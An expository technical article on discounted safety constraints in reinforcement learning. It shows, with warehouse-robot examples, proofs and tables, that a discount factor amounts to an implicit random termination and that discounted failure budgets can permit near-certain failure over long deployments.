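# Discount factors as implicit termination hazards in safe reinforcement learning constraints

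## What is a discounted safety constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do along the way. A discounted safety constraint is a common form of this limit. The designer assigns a harm score to each harmful event, adds up the scores over a run with weights that shrink at every step, and requires the expected total to stay below a fixed number.

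### Reward, cost and budget

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a warehouse robot might make 10 decisions a second and risk colliding with shelves, carts or people. At each step, the robot is in a state, such as its position and speed and the positions of whatever is nearby, and takes an action, such as braking or turning. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) notes that this Markov assumption is a property of the model, not the robot, so a designer who finds that the past still matters can usually add more of it to the state. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each step, the agent receives a reward r_t, such as a point for each parcel delivered. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward t steps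 ahead by γ^t, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c_t and a limit d on its expected discounted sum. The limit d is the budget:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] over policies π, subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

Both sums run from t = 0 to infinity, and E is the average over all the runs the policy can produce. If each contact has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, a run in which the robot touches something after two seconds, five seconds and one minute (steps 20, 50 and 600) has a discounted cost of 0.82 + 0.61 + 0.002, or about 1.43, with almost none of it from the contact at one minute.

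*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Linear programming finds the best policy when the problem is finite and the transition probabilities are known. Methods for policies with thousands of parameters were lacking, so Achiam and colleagues developed one that changes a neural network in small steps and bounds how far any step can overshoot the budget. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots. The inequality has hardly changed since. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses the same one, and its novelty is that the agent must learn the cost and the budget from human judgements.

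### Recurring costs and one-off failures

The symbol c_t can stand for either a recurring cost or a one-off failure. A recurring cost counts every event, so each scrape along a shelf adds 1. A one-off failure adds 1 when the robot first enters an unsafe state and nothing after that. Running a person over or driving off the edge of a loading dock is a one-off failure, because later steps can't undo it or meaningfully add to it. If the failure time τ is the step at which the robot first enters an unsafe state, the discounted cost of the run is γ^τ, or zero if the robot never fails. The constraint becomes E[γ^τ] ≤ δ, where δ is the budget for a single failure.

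The choice is easy to overlook, because both costs can start from the same list of unsafe states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common constraint that adds 1 for every step spent in an unsafe state. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, instead end the episode at the first violation. If the robot leans against a shelf for three seconds, the undiscounted cost is 30 in the survey's version and 1 in *Recovery RL*. The difference shows in the formula by which Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate future risk Q from one step to the next:

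Q(now) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(next)].

When c = 1, the factor (1 − c) removes everything that would have come later.

Li and colleagues observe that when costs can recur, one violation tends to set off others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position a moment later. Total costs per run are therefore often heavy-tailed, and the average in the constraint may depend on a few very bad runs.

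### How far ahead the weights reach

The weights 1, γ, γ², and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon: the discounted total carries as much weight as that many steps at full weight. (It is also the mean lifetime of a task that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step.) For the warehouse robot the figures are short:

| γ | Effective horizon | Time that holds 99% of the weight | Weight of a contact after one minute | Weight of a contact after one hour |
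|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps, 10 seconds | 459 steps, 46 seconds | 0.0024 | about 10^−157 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps, 100 seconds | 4,603 steps, under 8 minutes | 0.55 | about 2 × 10^−16 |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines the effective horizon as the time that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. The table's third column shows this horizon for ε = 1%. The two measures differ by a factor of nearly five, but both are far shorter than a working day.

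The period that a safety limit covers depends as much on the number of steps per second as on γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes 100 decisions a second has an effective horizon of one second, while a robot that makes 10 decisions a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds.

### Why researchers discount

Without discounting, the total cost over an endless run may be infinite. A robot that scrapes a shelf once a minute and one that scrapes a shelf every second both accumulate infinite cost, so even the better robot would exceed any finite budget. With γ < 1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Keeping the total finite is a good reason to discount a recurring cost, but it doesn't apply to a one-off failure, whose total is at most 1 even without a discount.

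Discounting also helps with computation, including for one-off failures. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. It must equal the expected cost of the present step plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The Bellman operator takes any guess at V and returns the right-hand side of that equation as a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most m in every state, they differ by at most γm after one application, because the formula uses the guess only in the term multiplied by γ. An operator that shrinks all differences in this way is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly converges to the same answer from any starting guess. This is the source of the strong convergence guarantees that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the advantages of discounting. Convergence can be slow when γ is close to 1. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes up to 459 applications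 for γ = 0.99 and up to 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

At γ = 1 the shrinking stops. If the robot is parked permanently in a charging bay where it can hit nothing, the undiscounted equation is V = V. Any number satisfies this, so the recursion alone cannot establish that the bay is safe. With discounting the equation becomes V = γV, which only V = 0 satisfies. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) encounters this difficulty with the probability of staying safe forever. Because the recursion for that probability is not a contraction in general, the paper uses a discounted substitute to obtain a contraction.

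The remaining mathematical advantage is duality. A designer can replace the constraint with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, raising λ when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. For each fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. In a general optimisation problem, the best λ gives only an upper bound on the reward achievable under the constraint, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for this problem, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly inside the limits (Slater's condition).

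The problem is not convex in the policy, because averaging two policies state by state does not average their expected discounted rewards and costs. The proof therefore uses the occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. These measures form a convex set, and the expected discounted reward and cost are both linear in them. Any mixture of two policies' rewards and costs can therefore be achieved by a single policy, which is enough to close the duality gap.

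Strong duality does not hold in every setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range, and the duality gap is positive. The gap is zero if the designer knows the probability exactly.

Duality also helps explain why the cost so often has the same discount factor as the reward. When the two factors are equal, the reward and weighted cost merge into a single value function, which Wachi and colleagues give as one reason the expected-cost constraint is popular. The definition of a CMDP does not require equal factors, and both the survey and Thananjeyan and colleagues give the cost its own. If a designer uses one γ for both, a value chosen for parcel deliveries also determines how much a late collision counts.

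Finite sums, contraction and duality make the problem easier to solve, but they don't justify treating a collision in an hour as less important than a collision now. That requires a claim about the world, and the literature offers some. Economists discount because a reward received early can be invested, a reason that is hard to apply to collisions. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) mentions that we are often unsure how long the process will last. Boutilier and colleagues say more definitely that discounting suits a process that stops with a fixed probability at every step, such as the operation of a robot that can break down. They also warn that one should check whether discounting is appropriate in each case. For a safety limit, this means checking whether the machine's life is really as short as the discount factor implies.

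### Expected cost, probability of failure, and no failure at all

A limit on expected cost is one of several kinds of safety constraint. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that over one shift robot A has a 50% chance of a single collision, while robot B has a 1% chance of getting stuck and colliding 50 times. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so an expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows both. A 5% limit on the probability of any collision allows only B, and a ban on collisions excludes both. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that cumulative and probabilistic constraints are not equivalent, though a suitable choice of cost can make the cumulative constraint imply the probabilistic one. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that their constraint becomes a robust control problem, in which no violation is acceptable, when the discount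 factor for risk is 1 and the budget is 0.

The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the chance of any failure below 5%. Wachi and colleagues report that control theorists use a limit on the expected number in place of the probability limit, which is hard to handle directly. This substitute is cautious because it rules out B as well as A.

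But the inequality depends on weighting every time step equally. Suppose the robot is certain to collide exactly one minute after it starts. Its probability of failure is 1, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.0024, well within a budget of 5% or even 1%. When later costs count for less, a small expected cost no longer guarantees a small probability of failure, so an unsafe policy can satisfy the constraint.

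How much this matters depends on how long the robot runs. In a task that ends after ten seconds, γ = 0.99 leaves even the last step with more than a third of the full weight, so the discounted figure is a fair summary of the risk. Many robots, however, run with no set end. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana et al., 2019) defines a safe policy as one that keeps the agent inside the safe set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, which is closer to what a warehouse owner presumably wants. Even that standard may be impossible to meet over an endless run, because if the failure hazard, the probability of failing at the current step given no failure so far, never falls below some positive level, failure is certain eventually. The problem with a discounted limit is that its weights fade within seconds or minutes, while the robot it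 applies to may run for years.

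## Why is discounting equivalent to a random end of the task?

A discounted cost equals the average total cost an agent would incur if it had a fixed chance of being stopped permanently after each step. Suppose someone rolls a hundred-sided die after each step the warehouse robot takes, and stops the robot for good when the die shows 1. The expected number of contacts before the stop, each counted in full, is exactly the expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99, whatever policy the robot follows. The chance of stopping on each roll, 1 − γ, is the termination hazard.

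### The proof

Let T be the last step the robot takes, counting from step 0. To reach step t, the robot has to survive t rolls, each with probability γ. Therefore

P(T ≥ t) = γ^t and P(T = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t.

The formula for P(T = t) has an extra factor because the roll after step t must stop the robot. These probabilities form a geometric distribution, and T is called the geometric horizon.

Now write 1(T ≥ t) for an indicator that equals 1 if the robot takes step t and 0 if it has already stopped. The total cost up to the end is then an infinite sum in which the indicator deletes everything after T:

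E[Σ_{t≤T} c_t] = E[Σ 1(T ≥ t) c_t] (rewriting the total)

= Σ E[1(T ≥ t) c_t] (exchanging sum and expectation)

= Σ P(T ≥ t) E[c_t] (independence)

= Σ γ^t E[c_t] (the geometric distribution)

= E[Σ γ^t c_t] (exchanging back).

Swapping the sum and the expectation needs justification because the sum is infinite. The swap is always valid for nonnegative costs. For rewards, which can have either sign, it is valid if their absolute values never exceed some bound M, because the expected absolute values of the terms then sum to at most M/(1 − γ).

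Independence lets us split the expected value of the product 1(T ≥ t) c_t into a product of expected values. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) formally assumes this independence for every policy and every starting state. The paper derives the same weights by averaging over the possible horizons. The cost of step t is included in the total for every horizon of t or longer, so its weight is the combined probability of those horizons, P(T ≥ t).

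The die must not depend on where the robot is or what it does, and the robot must not know the result in advance. In practice, this is the assumption most likely to fail. A robot that knew which step was its last could drive differently as that step approached, and its costs would then depend on T. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) rule this out by hiding each episode's length from the learner during the episode. They contrast their setting with stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent tries to reach a goal at low cost and so largely controls how long the task takes. The equivalence fails in those problems because different policies produce different distributions of length.

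The error can be large. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot hit something at every step in half of its runs, and in the other half it hits nothing. If both kinds of run last 100 steps on average, the expected number of contacts per run is 50. But if the contacts damage the robot, so that bad runs last 10 steps on average and good runs last 190, the expected number is only 5. Weighting each step by the overall probability of reaching it would still give 50, because the average lifetime is still 100 steps.

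### Termination as part of the model

A designer can also build the random ending into the MDP by adding an absorbing state, "off", which has no cost and which the robot can never leave. The designer multiplies every original transition probability by γ, assigns the remaining 1 − γ to "off", and removes the discount. For example, with γ = 0.99, if braking used to bring the robot to rest with probability 0.8, it now does so with probability 0.792, and the robot switches off with probability 0.01.

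Let V(s) be the expected total cost from state s in this enlarged model. It satisfies

V(s) = E[c] + γ E[V(next)] + (1 − γ) × 0,

where "next" follows the original transition probabilities. This is the discounted Bellman equation. With bounded costs the equation has only one bounded solution, so every policy has the same expected cost in the two models. The construction also explains why discounting resolves the case of the robot parked in its charging bay: in the enlarged model even a parked robot will eventually switch off.

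Here the robot incurs each step's cost before the die roll, so the cost of step 0 always counts in full. If the roll came first, every term in the sum would gain another factor of γ.

### Shapley's stopping games

The idea of a random end predates reinforcement learning. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move through a set of states, with one player winning what the other loses at each step. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. If one player has no choices to make, the game reduces to an MDP.

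In Shapley's model the current state and the two players' moves determine the payoff, the probabilities of the next state and the probability that play stops. This last probability is always positive. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, works through the consequences. Let s be the smallest stopping probability in the game and M the largest payoff. Play survives t steps with probability at most (1 − s)^t, so the expected total is at most

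M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + ... = M/s.

In Shapley's stochastic games, play stops with probability at least s in each round, and no payoff is larger than M in absolute value. Because play can stop, the expected total payoff is at most M/s in absolute value, and Shapley's method for finding the value of the game is a contraction that multiplies the error by at most 1 − s in each iteration. With s = 1 − γ and M = 1, these become the familiar bound of 1/(1 − γ) and contraction factor of γ for discounted costs.

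A game with a constant stopping probability is equivalent to an ordinary discounted game. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) interprets the discount rate as either the players' impatience or the probability that the game stops after each stage. It credits Shapley with noting that stopping probabilities can also vary with the state and the actions. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), by Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp, drops Shapley's requirement that play must end and gives an algorithm for games that go on forever.

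Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), a standard textbook, includes the equivalence for a single decision-maker, and it is still a normal way to teach the subject. In *Discounted MDP* (2025), lecture notes for a reinforcement learning course, Cesa-Bianchi treats the horizon as random and uses this to explain why backward induction does not apply. Backward induction starts from the last step, and in a discounted problem no step is certain to be the last.

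### The lifetime that a discount factor assumes

At γ = 0.99, the assumed lifetime has a mean of 100 steps, but only 37% of robots run longer than that. One in a hundred stops after its first step, and half stop within 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps per second. About 1% run for more than 459 steps. The weight of 0.0024 on a contact after one minute is the probability that the robot is still running at that point.

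*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) measures the fraction of a game that has been completed by adding up the discount weights of the steps so far. At any step, that fraction is also the probability that a game with a random end would already be over.

The geometric lifetime is also memoryless. Given that the robot has reached step t, the probability that it will take at least s more steps is γ^(t+s)/γ^t = γ^s, which doesn't depend on t. The expected number of remaining steps is therefore 100 whether the robot has been running for an hour or has just been switched on. Since the prospects from a given state are the same at every age, the best policy for an ordinary discounted reward can depend only on the state. Memorylessness describes real machines less well, because bearings wear and batteries degrade, so the hazard usually rises late in life, and manufacturing defects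 can make it high at the start.

### Lifetimes that are not geometric

Only one line of the proof uses the geometric distribution, the one that replaces P(T ≥ t) with γ^t. For any other random length H that is independent of the trajectory, the weight on a step is the probability that the task lasts long enough to include it. Mandal and colleagues, who count steps from 1, write this as

γ(h) = P(H ≥ h).

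γ(h) is a survival function. The paper's main example is a visit to an online platform, whose length varies between users but follows a predictable distribution. A task of fixed length is a special case, with weight 1 up to the last step and 0 afterwards. If a robot always runs for exactly 100 steps, a contact on step 91 has weight 1, and step 151 has weight 0 because the robot never reaches it. If the robot's lifetime is instead geometric with the same mean, the weights are 0.40 and 0.22.

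The argument also works in reverse. Any weights that start at 1 and never increase define a random lifetime, in which the task ends at step h with probability γ(h) − γ(h+1). If the weights level off above zero, that level is the probability that the task never ends. Increasing weights, which a designer might want so that later harm counts for more than early harm, can't be expressed as a random end, because the probability of surviving to a later step can't be higher than the probability of surviving to an earlier one.

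The weights sum to the task's mean lifetime, which Mandal and colleagues require to be finite. This requirement allows weights of 1/h^p for any p above 1, but rules out the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+h). With hyperbolic weights, the task is certain to end, but its mean lifetime is infinite, so a robot that scrapes a shelf at every step has an infinite expected cost.

If the discounting isn't geometric, the hazard changes as the task goes on. The ratio γ(h+1)/γ(h) is the probability that the task continues after step h, given that it has lasted that long. With weights of 1/h², the task has a 75% chance of ending after the first step, about 17% after the tenth and about 2% after the hundredth. A task that has already lasted a long time is likely to last much longer, so the best action in a given state may depend on how many steps have passed. The learning algorithm of Mandal and colleagues therefore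 keeps a separate table of action values for each step, up to a cutoff beyond which little weight remains.

Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and colleagues combine a random end with ordinary discounting. Their model multiplies the cost of a later step by both a discount factor, which may reflect interest rates, and the probability of surviving that long. If costs lose 0.1% of their value per step for financial reasons and a machine survives each step with probability 0.99, the combined factor per step is 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. Someone who sees only the combined factor can't tell how much of it comes from each cause. The model also allows no financial discount, in which case a random end with a finite mean is enough to keep the total of bounded costs finite. The paper gives the example of a machine with a random working life and a cost of one per period, so the total cost measures how long the machine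 runs.

### A sum or an average

Many papers multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1. *Black-box Off-policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the discounted reward this way, which makes it an average over the states and actions the policy visits, with early visits weighted more heavily.

If the task ends at random, this average is the expected cost of the final step alone, E[c_T], because the weight (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that step t is the last. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) describes a stopping game with this rule, in which the player receives a single payoff when the game ends and the last state determines its size. In the game that Kalogiannis describes, payoffs accumulate at every step. When the stopping probability is constant, the expected payoffs of the two games differ by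 a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

P(T ≥ t) and P(T = t) are easy to confuse. In a remark in the preprint of *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain and colleagues derive the equivalence by the same route as the proof above, but they use P(T = t) = γ^t(1 − γ) where the proof needs P(T ≥ t). The remark therefore equates the expected total reward up to T with (1 − γ) Σ γ^t E[r_t]. If the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, however, the expected total is 100 and the other expression is 1.

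The extra factor doesn't matter for the remark, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises it. The factor also doesn't affect the paper's safety constraint, which uses the plain sum and puts 1/(1 − γ) in the threshold. If the required safety level is 95% and the assumed lifetime is 100 steps, the constraint allows an expected 5 unsafe steps, ignoring the extra margin that the paper adds.

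When a constraint has a fixed budget, the same factor changes which policies satisfy it. Suppose the warehouse owner sets d = 1, meaning one expected contact per assumed lifetime, but an engineer applies this number to the normalised cost. If each step costs at most 1, the normalised cost can never exceed 1, so every policy satisfies the limit, even one that hits a shelf at every step. To keep the original meaning, the engineer would have to reduce the budget to 0.01. To interpret a published budget, the reader therefore has to know whether it limits a sum or an average.

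### Only expectations carry over

The discounted cost and the total cost up to a random end have the same expected value, but their distributions can be very different. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99. Its discounted cost is exactly 100 in every run. If the task instead ends with probability 0.01 after each step, the total cost is the number of steps the robot takes. This total also has a mean of 100, but its standard deviation is about 99.5. It exceeds 100 with probability 0.37, and one run in twenty has a total of 299 or more.

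For a fixed sequence of costs, averaging the total cost over the die rolls that decide when the run ends gives Σ γ^t c_t. The only uncertainty left in the discounted cost is about the robot and its surroundings, so its variance cannot exceed that of the total cost up to the random end.

A limit on the probability of a high cost can be easier or harder to satisfy with the discounted sum than with the total up to a random end. Suppose the cost may exceed 100 in at most 5% of runs. The robot that scrapes a shelf at every step satisfies this rule if the cost is the discounted sum, but violates it by a wide margin if the cost is the total up to a random end. Now suppose at most half of all runs may have any cost, and a different robot always makes its only contact at step 100. Its discounted cost is 0.37 in every run, so it breaks the rule. With a random end, only 37% of runs reach step 100, so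 it complies.

The same problem affects limits on variance and on quantiles, such as the cost that only the worst 5% of runs exceed. A designer who applies one of these limits to the discounted cost can't justify it by saying that the robot might stop at any time. To limit risk under a random lifetime, the designer has to add the absorbing state to the model and apply the limit to the distribution of the undiscounted total cost.

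One-off failures are a partial exception. When a failure can happen only once, the total cost up to the random end is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it equals 1. E[γ^τ] is therefore the probability that the robot fails before the die stops it, even though the discounted cost of a single run, γ^τ, is usually neither 0 nor 1.

### Is discounting only a mathematical device?

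Many designers would reply that they never meant to assume a short life. They would say that they chose γ to keep the sums finite and the equations solvable, and that nothing ends the task at random. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* gives this reply some support, since it says the discount factor can be interpreted as a probability of stopping, an interest rate, or a set of weights on the stages of the game. It calls these interpretations equivalent for all purposes, which is correct for the expected payoffs it studies.

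Choosing a different interpretation of the discount factor can't make a constraint stricter. Whatever the designer intended, a policy meets the discounted budget if and only if its expected undiscounted cost up to the random end is within the same budget. The interpretation changes only what the designer has to justify. Under the interest rate interpretation, that is why a collision in one minute is only 0.24% as bad as a collision now, and under the random end interpretation, it is why the robot has only a 0.24% chance of still running by then.

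The reply is more persuasive for rewards. If a robot trained with γ = 0.99 delivers parcels efficiently all day, it hardly matters that its training objective assumed a task lasting ten seconds, because the owner can judge the robot by counting the parcels it delivers. Mandal and colleagues make a similarly harmless assumption in the opposite direction. Their episodes do end at random, and they introduce the endless discounted problem, which they call unrealistic, only to design and analyse their algorithm.

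Discounting is harder to treat purely as a device when it applies to a safety budget, because the budget is usually the safety claim itself. An owner who hears that the expected cost is below 1 will take this as a statement about how often the robot hits things. The designer can still use the discounted constraint to find a policy, then measure the policy's undiscounted cost over runs of realistic length and use that measurement as the evidence for safety. Without it, a budget of δ = 0.01 on a one-off failure guarantees only that the robot has at most a 1% chance of failing before an imaginary random shutdown, which comes after ten seconds on average.

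## How much failure does a discounted budget permit over a long deployment?

When a failure can happen only once, a discounted budget permits a much higher probability of failure over a long deployment than the budget itself. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1%, a warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second can satisfy the constraint and still have a 97% chance of running someone over within an hour, assuming it is equally likely to do so at every step. If the robot is safe at first and the risk is concentrated later, it can satisfy the constraint even though it is certain to run someone over within 46 seconds.

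### Failing before the assumed end

For a one-off failure at step τ, the discounted cost γ^τ is the chance that the geometric horizon T reaches that step, so the expected discounted cost is the probability of failing before the assumed end:

E[γ^τ] = P(τ ≤ T).

A budget of δ limits only this probability, and failures after the assumed last step don't count at all.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* proves the same identity for the complementary event. The paper defines a discounted safety value as

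(1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1(no failure up to step t)],

and its second proposition shows that this equals P(τ > T), the probability that the task ends before any failure. The proof takes one line. The factor (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that T = t, so the sum averages the probability of being safe up to step t over all the possible last steps. The recursion for this value is also easy to interpret. An unsafe state has value 0, and a safe state has value (1 − γ) + γ E[value of the next state], where 1 − γ is the chance that the task ends there and then, with the robot still safe.

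Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, write their safety constraint directly as an average over horizons:

(1 − γ) Σ γ^h P(the first h steps are safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call it a chance constraint, a limit on a probability. They say that such an average arises naturally in discounted problems because the discounted reward is a weighted average of undiscounted rewards over different horizons. Each horizon's weight is its probability under a geometric distribution, so short horizons get most of the weight.

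The paper's indexing is inconsistent by one step. In the main text, a segment of length h covers steps 0 to h − 1, which makes the average failure probability γE[γ^τ]. In the appendix proof, the segment also includes step h, which makes it E[γ^τ]. Only the appendix version matches the discounted cost that the paper constrains. Under the main text's definition, a nominal budget of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 would allow E[γ^τ] to reach 0.0101. This 1% difference is harmless, but at γ = 0.9 the budget would be 11% looser.

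Wagener and colleagues also prove a lemma that helps in comparing budgets from different papers. If a robot that has failed stays failed, the discounted share of time it spends failed is E[γ^τ], which is also the probability that it fails at or before step T. If a designer instead charges 1 for every step after the failure and doesn't multiply by 1 − γ, the cost is E[γ^τ]/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 100 times larger, so a budget of 1 on that cost is the same constraint as a budget of 1% on a single failure.

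### Failure at a constant rate

Suppose that the failure hazard h is the same at every step. The probability of failing at step t is then h(1 − h)^t, and

E[γ^τ] = h Σ (γ(1 − h))^t = h / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

This is the result of a race between two hazards. At each step the robot fails with probability h, and if it doesn't fail, the imaginary die stops it with probability 1 − γ. The formula gives the chance that the failure comes first. Setting it to at most δ and solving for h gives

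h ≤ δ(1 − γ) / (1 − δγ).

For small budgets, the shortest mean time to failure that the constraint allows is therefore roughly the effective horizon divided by δ. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the effective horizon is ten seconds, so a budget of δ = 0.01 allows a mean time to failure as short as about 1,000 seconds. The exact figure is 9,901 steps, or 16.5 minutes. The table shows what would happen over longer periods to robots that use up the whole budget, at the same step rate.

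| γ | Budget δ | Mean time to failure | Failure within an hour | Within a day | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 9,901 steps, 16.5 minutes | 97.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 99,901 steps, 2.8 hours | 30.3% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 99,001 steps, 2.75 hours | 30.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 990,001 steps, 27.5 hours | 3.6% | 58% | over 99.99% |

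Cutting the budget to a tenth has almost the same effect as making the effective horizon ten times longer. Neither change is nearly enough to keep the probability of failure over a year of operation below 1%. At γ = 0.99, that would require a budget of about 3 × 10^−9.

Any limit that covers only ten seconds lets risk accumulate over an hour, with or without a discount. Suppose a designer uses no discount, divides the robot's work into ten-second episodes, and allows a 1% chance of failure in each. An hour contains 360 episodes, so the robot fails within the hour with probability 1 − 0.99^360, or 97.3%, almost the same as in the first row of the table. The episode length is visible in the specification, but a reader has to calculate the discounted budget's ten-second horizon from γ and the number of steps per second.

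If the hazard is constant, the discounted budget is a usable specification, though its units are awkward. An engineer can convert δ into the hazard h, and h into a probability of failure over any period.

The same accumulation affects the guarantees of algorithms. In SAILR, a method by Wagener and colleagues, a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action whose danger exceeds that of the backup's own choice by more than a threshold η. Leaving aside errors in estimating the danger, they prove that the discounted probability of failure is at most η/(1 − γ) higher than under the backup policy alone. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, the increase is at most 1%. But if the backup is perfectly safe and the agent uses the whole allowance η at every step, its hazard is about 1 in 9,900 per step, and it has about a 97% probability of failing within an hour. The factor 1/(1 − γ) adds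 up the allowance over an assumed lifetime of only 100 steps, while an hour contains 36,000.

### The worst case

Nothing in the constraint requires the hazard to be constant. Without that assumption, all that a budget of δ implies about failure by step N is

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ min(1, δγ^−N).

This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large when its mean is small. The average over horizons gives the same bound. Horizons of N steps or more have a combined weight of γ^N, and for each of them the probability of failure is at least P(τ ≤ N). The average is therefore at least γ^N P(τ ≤ N), and the constraint requires it to be at most δ.

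At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2.7% at 100 steps and 20% at 300 steps. It is 100% from step 459 onwards, so the constraint provides no guarantee after 46 seconds.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Take a robot that fails at step N with probability δγ^−N and otherwise never fails. Its discounted cost is δγ^−N × γ^N = δ, so it satisfies the constraint exactly. For N = 459 the required probability exceeds 1, and even a robot that always fails at that step is within the budget. For example, a robot might drive steadily towards the unguarded edge of a loading dock that is 46 seconds away. Four robots with practically the same discounted cost can therefore have very different records:

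| When the failures happen | Discounted cost | Failure within 10 seconds | Within a minute | Within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 0, in 1% of runs | 0.0100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At a constant hazard of 1 in 9,901 | 0.0100 | 1% | 5.9% | 97.4% |
| At step 300, in 20.4% of runs | 0.0100 | 0% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| At step 459, in every run | 0.0099 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If every failure happens immediately, as with the first robot, the budget limits the probability of ever failing to δ, as it appears to. In general, a robot that uses up the whole budget can have a probability of eventual failure anywhere between δ and 1, and its discounted cost alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

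The bound also limits how much a designer can gain by tightening the budget. The constraint guarantees nothing once N reaches ln(1/δ)/ln(1/γ), which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the budget from 1% to 0.1% extends the guarantee from 459 to 688 steps, or by 23 seconds. With a constant hazard, the same reduction would make the mean time to failure ten times longer. Raising γ is more effective, since at γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.01 some guarantee remains until step 4,603, a little under eight minutes.

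The constraint also sets a lower bound on the mean time to failure, E[τ]. Since γ^x is convex in x, Jensen's inequality gives E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^E[τ], so E[τ] must be at least ln(1/δ)/ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this guarantees a mean of at least 458 steps, less than a twentieth of the 9,901 steps in the constant-hazard case.

These figures show how much failure the constraint permits. A real robot may do much better, since it may stay well below its budget and in many tasks the danger doesn't grow with time. But delayed harm is common enough in machines that the worst case deserves attention. Motors overheat, batteries run down, and a badly stacked load may shift only after several turns. Training might also steer an agent towards late failures, because discounting makes them count less against the budget.

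### When the budget is renewed

The worst case is possible only because the constraint applies once, at the start of the run. Ten seconds before the robot reaches the edge of the loading dock, its expected discounted cost from its current state is 0.37, far above the budget of 0.01. A constraint that also applied at this later state would have ruled out the policy.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* makes the related criticism that CMDPs limit only an expected total, so the agent may violate the safety requirement in particular states. The paper therefore requires safety in every state the agent visits.

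Suppose the discounted budget holds from every safe state the robot can reach. Then each time the robot starts a block of 100 steps, which lasts ten seconds, its probability of failing within that block is at most δγ^−100, or 2.7% for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Over a minute, the probability of failure is at most 15%, whereas a constraint imposed only at the start guarantees nothing over that time. Over an hour, even the renewed budget permits a 99.995% chance of failure, because the robot can fail in any of 360 blocks.

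The difference is much larger for small budgets. A year contains about 3.15 million blocks of 100 steps, so a renewed budget of about 1.2 × 10^−9 would keep the chance of failure over the year below 1%, whatever the pattern of hazards. That is only about 2.7 times stricter than the budget needed when the hazard is constant. A budget that applied only from the start would have to be smaller than 10^−1,000,000 to give the same guarantee.

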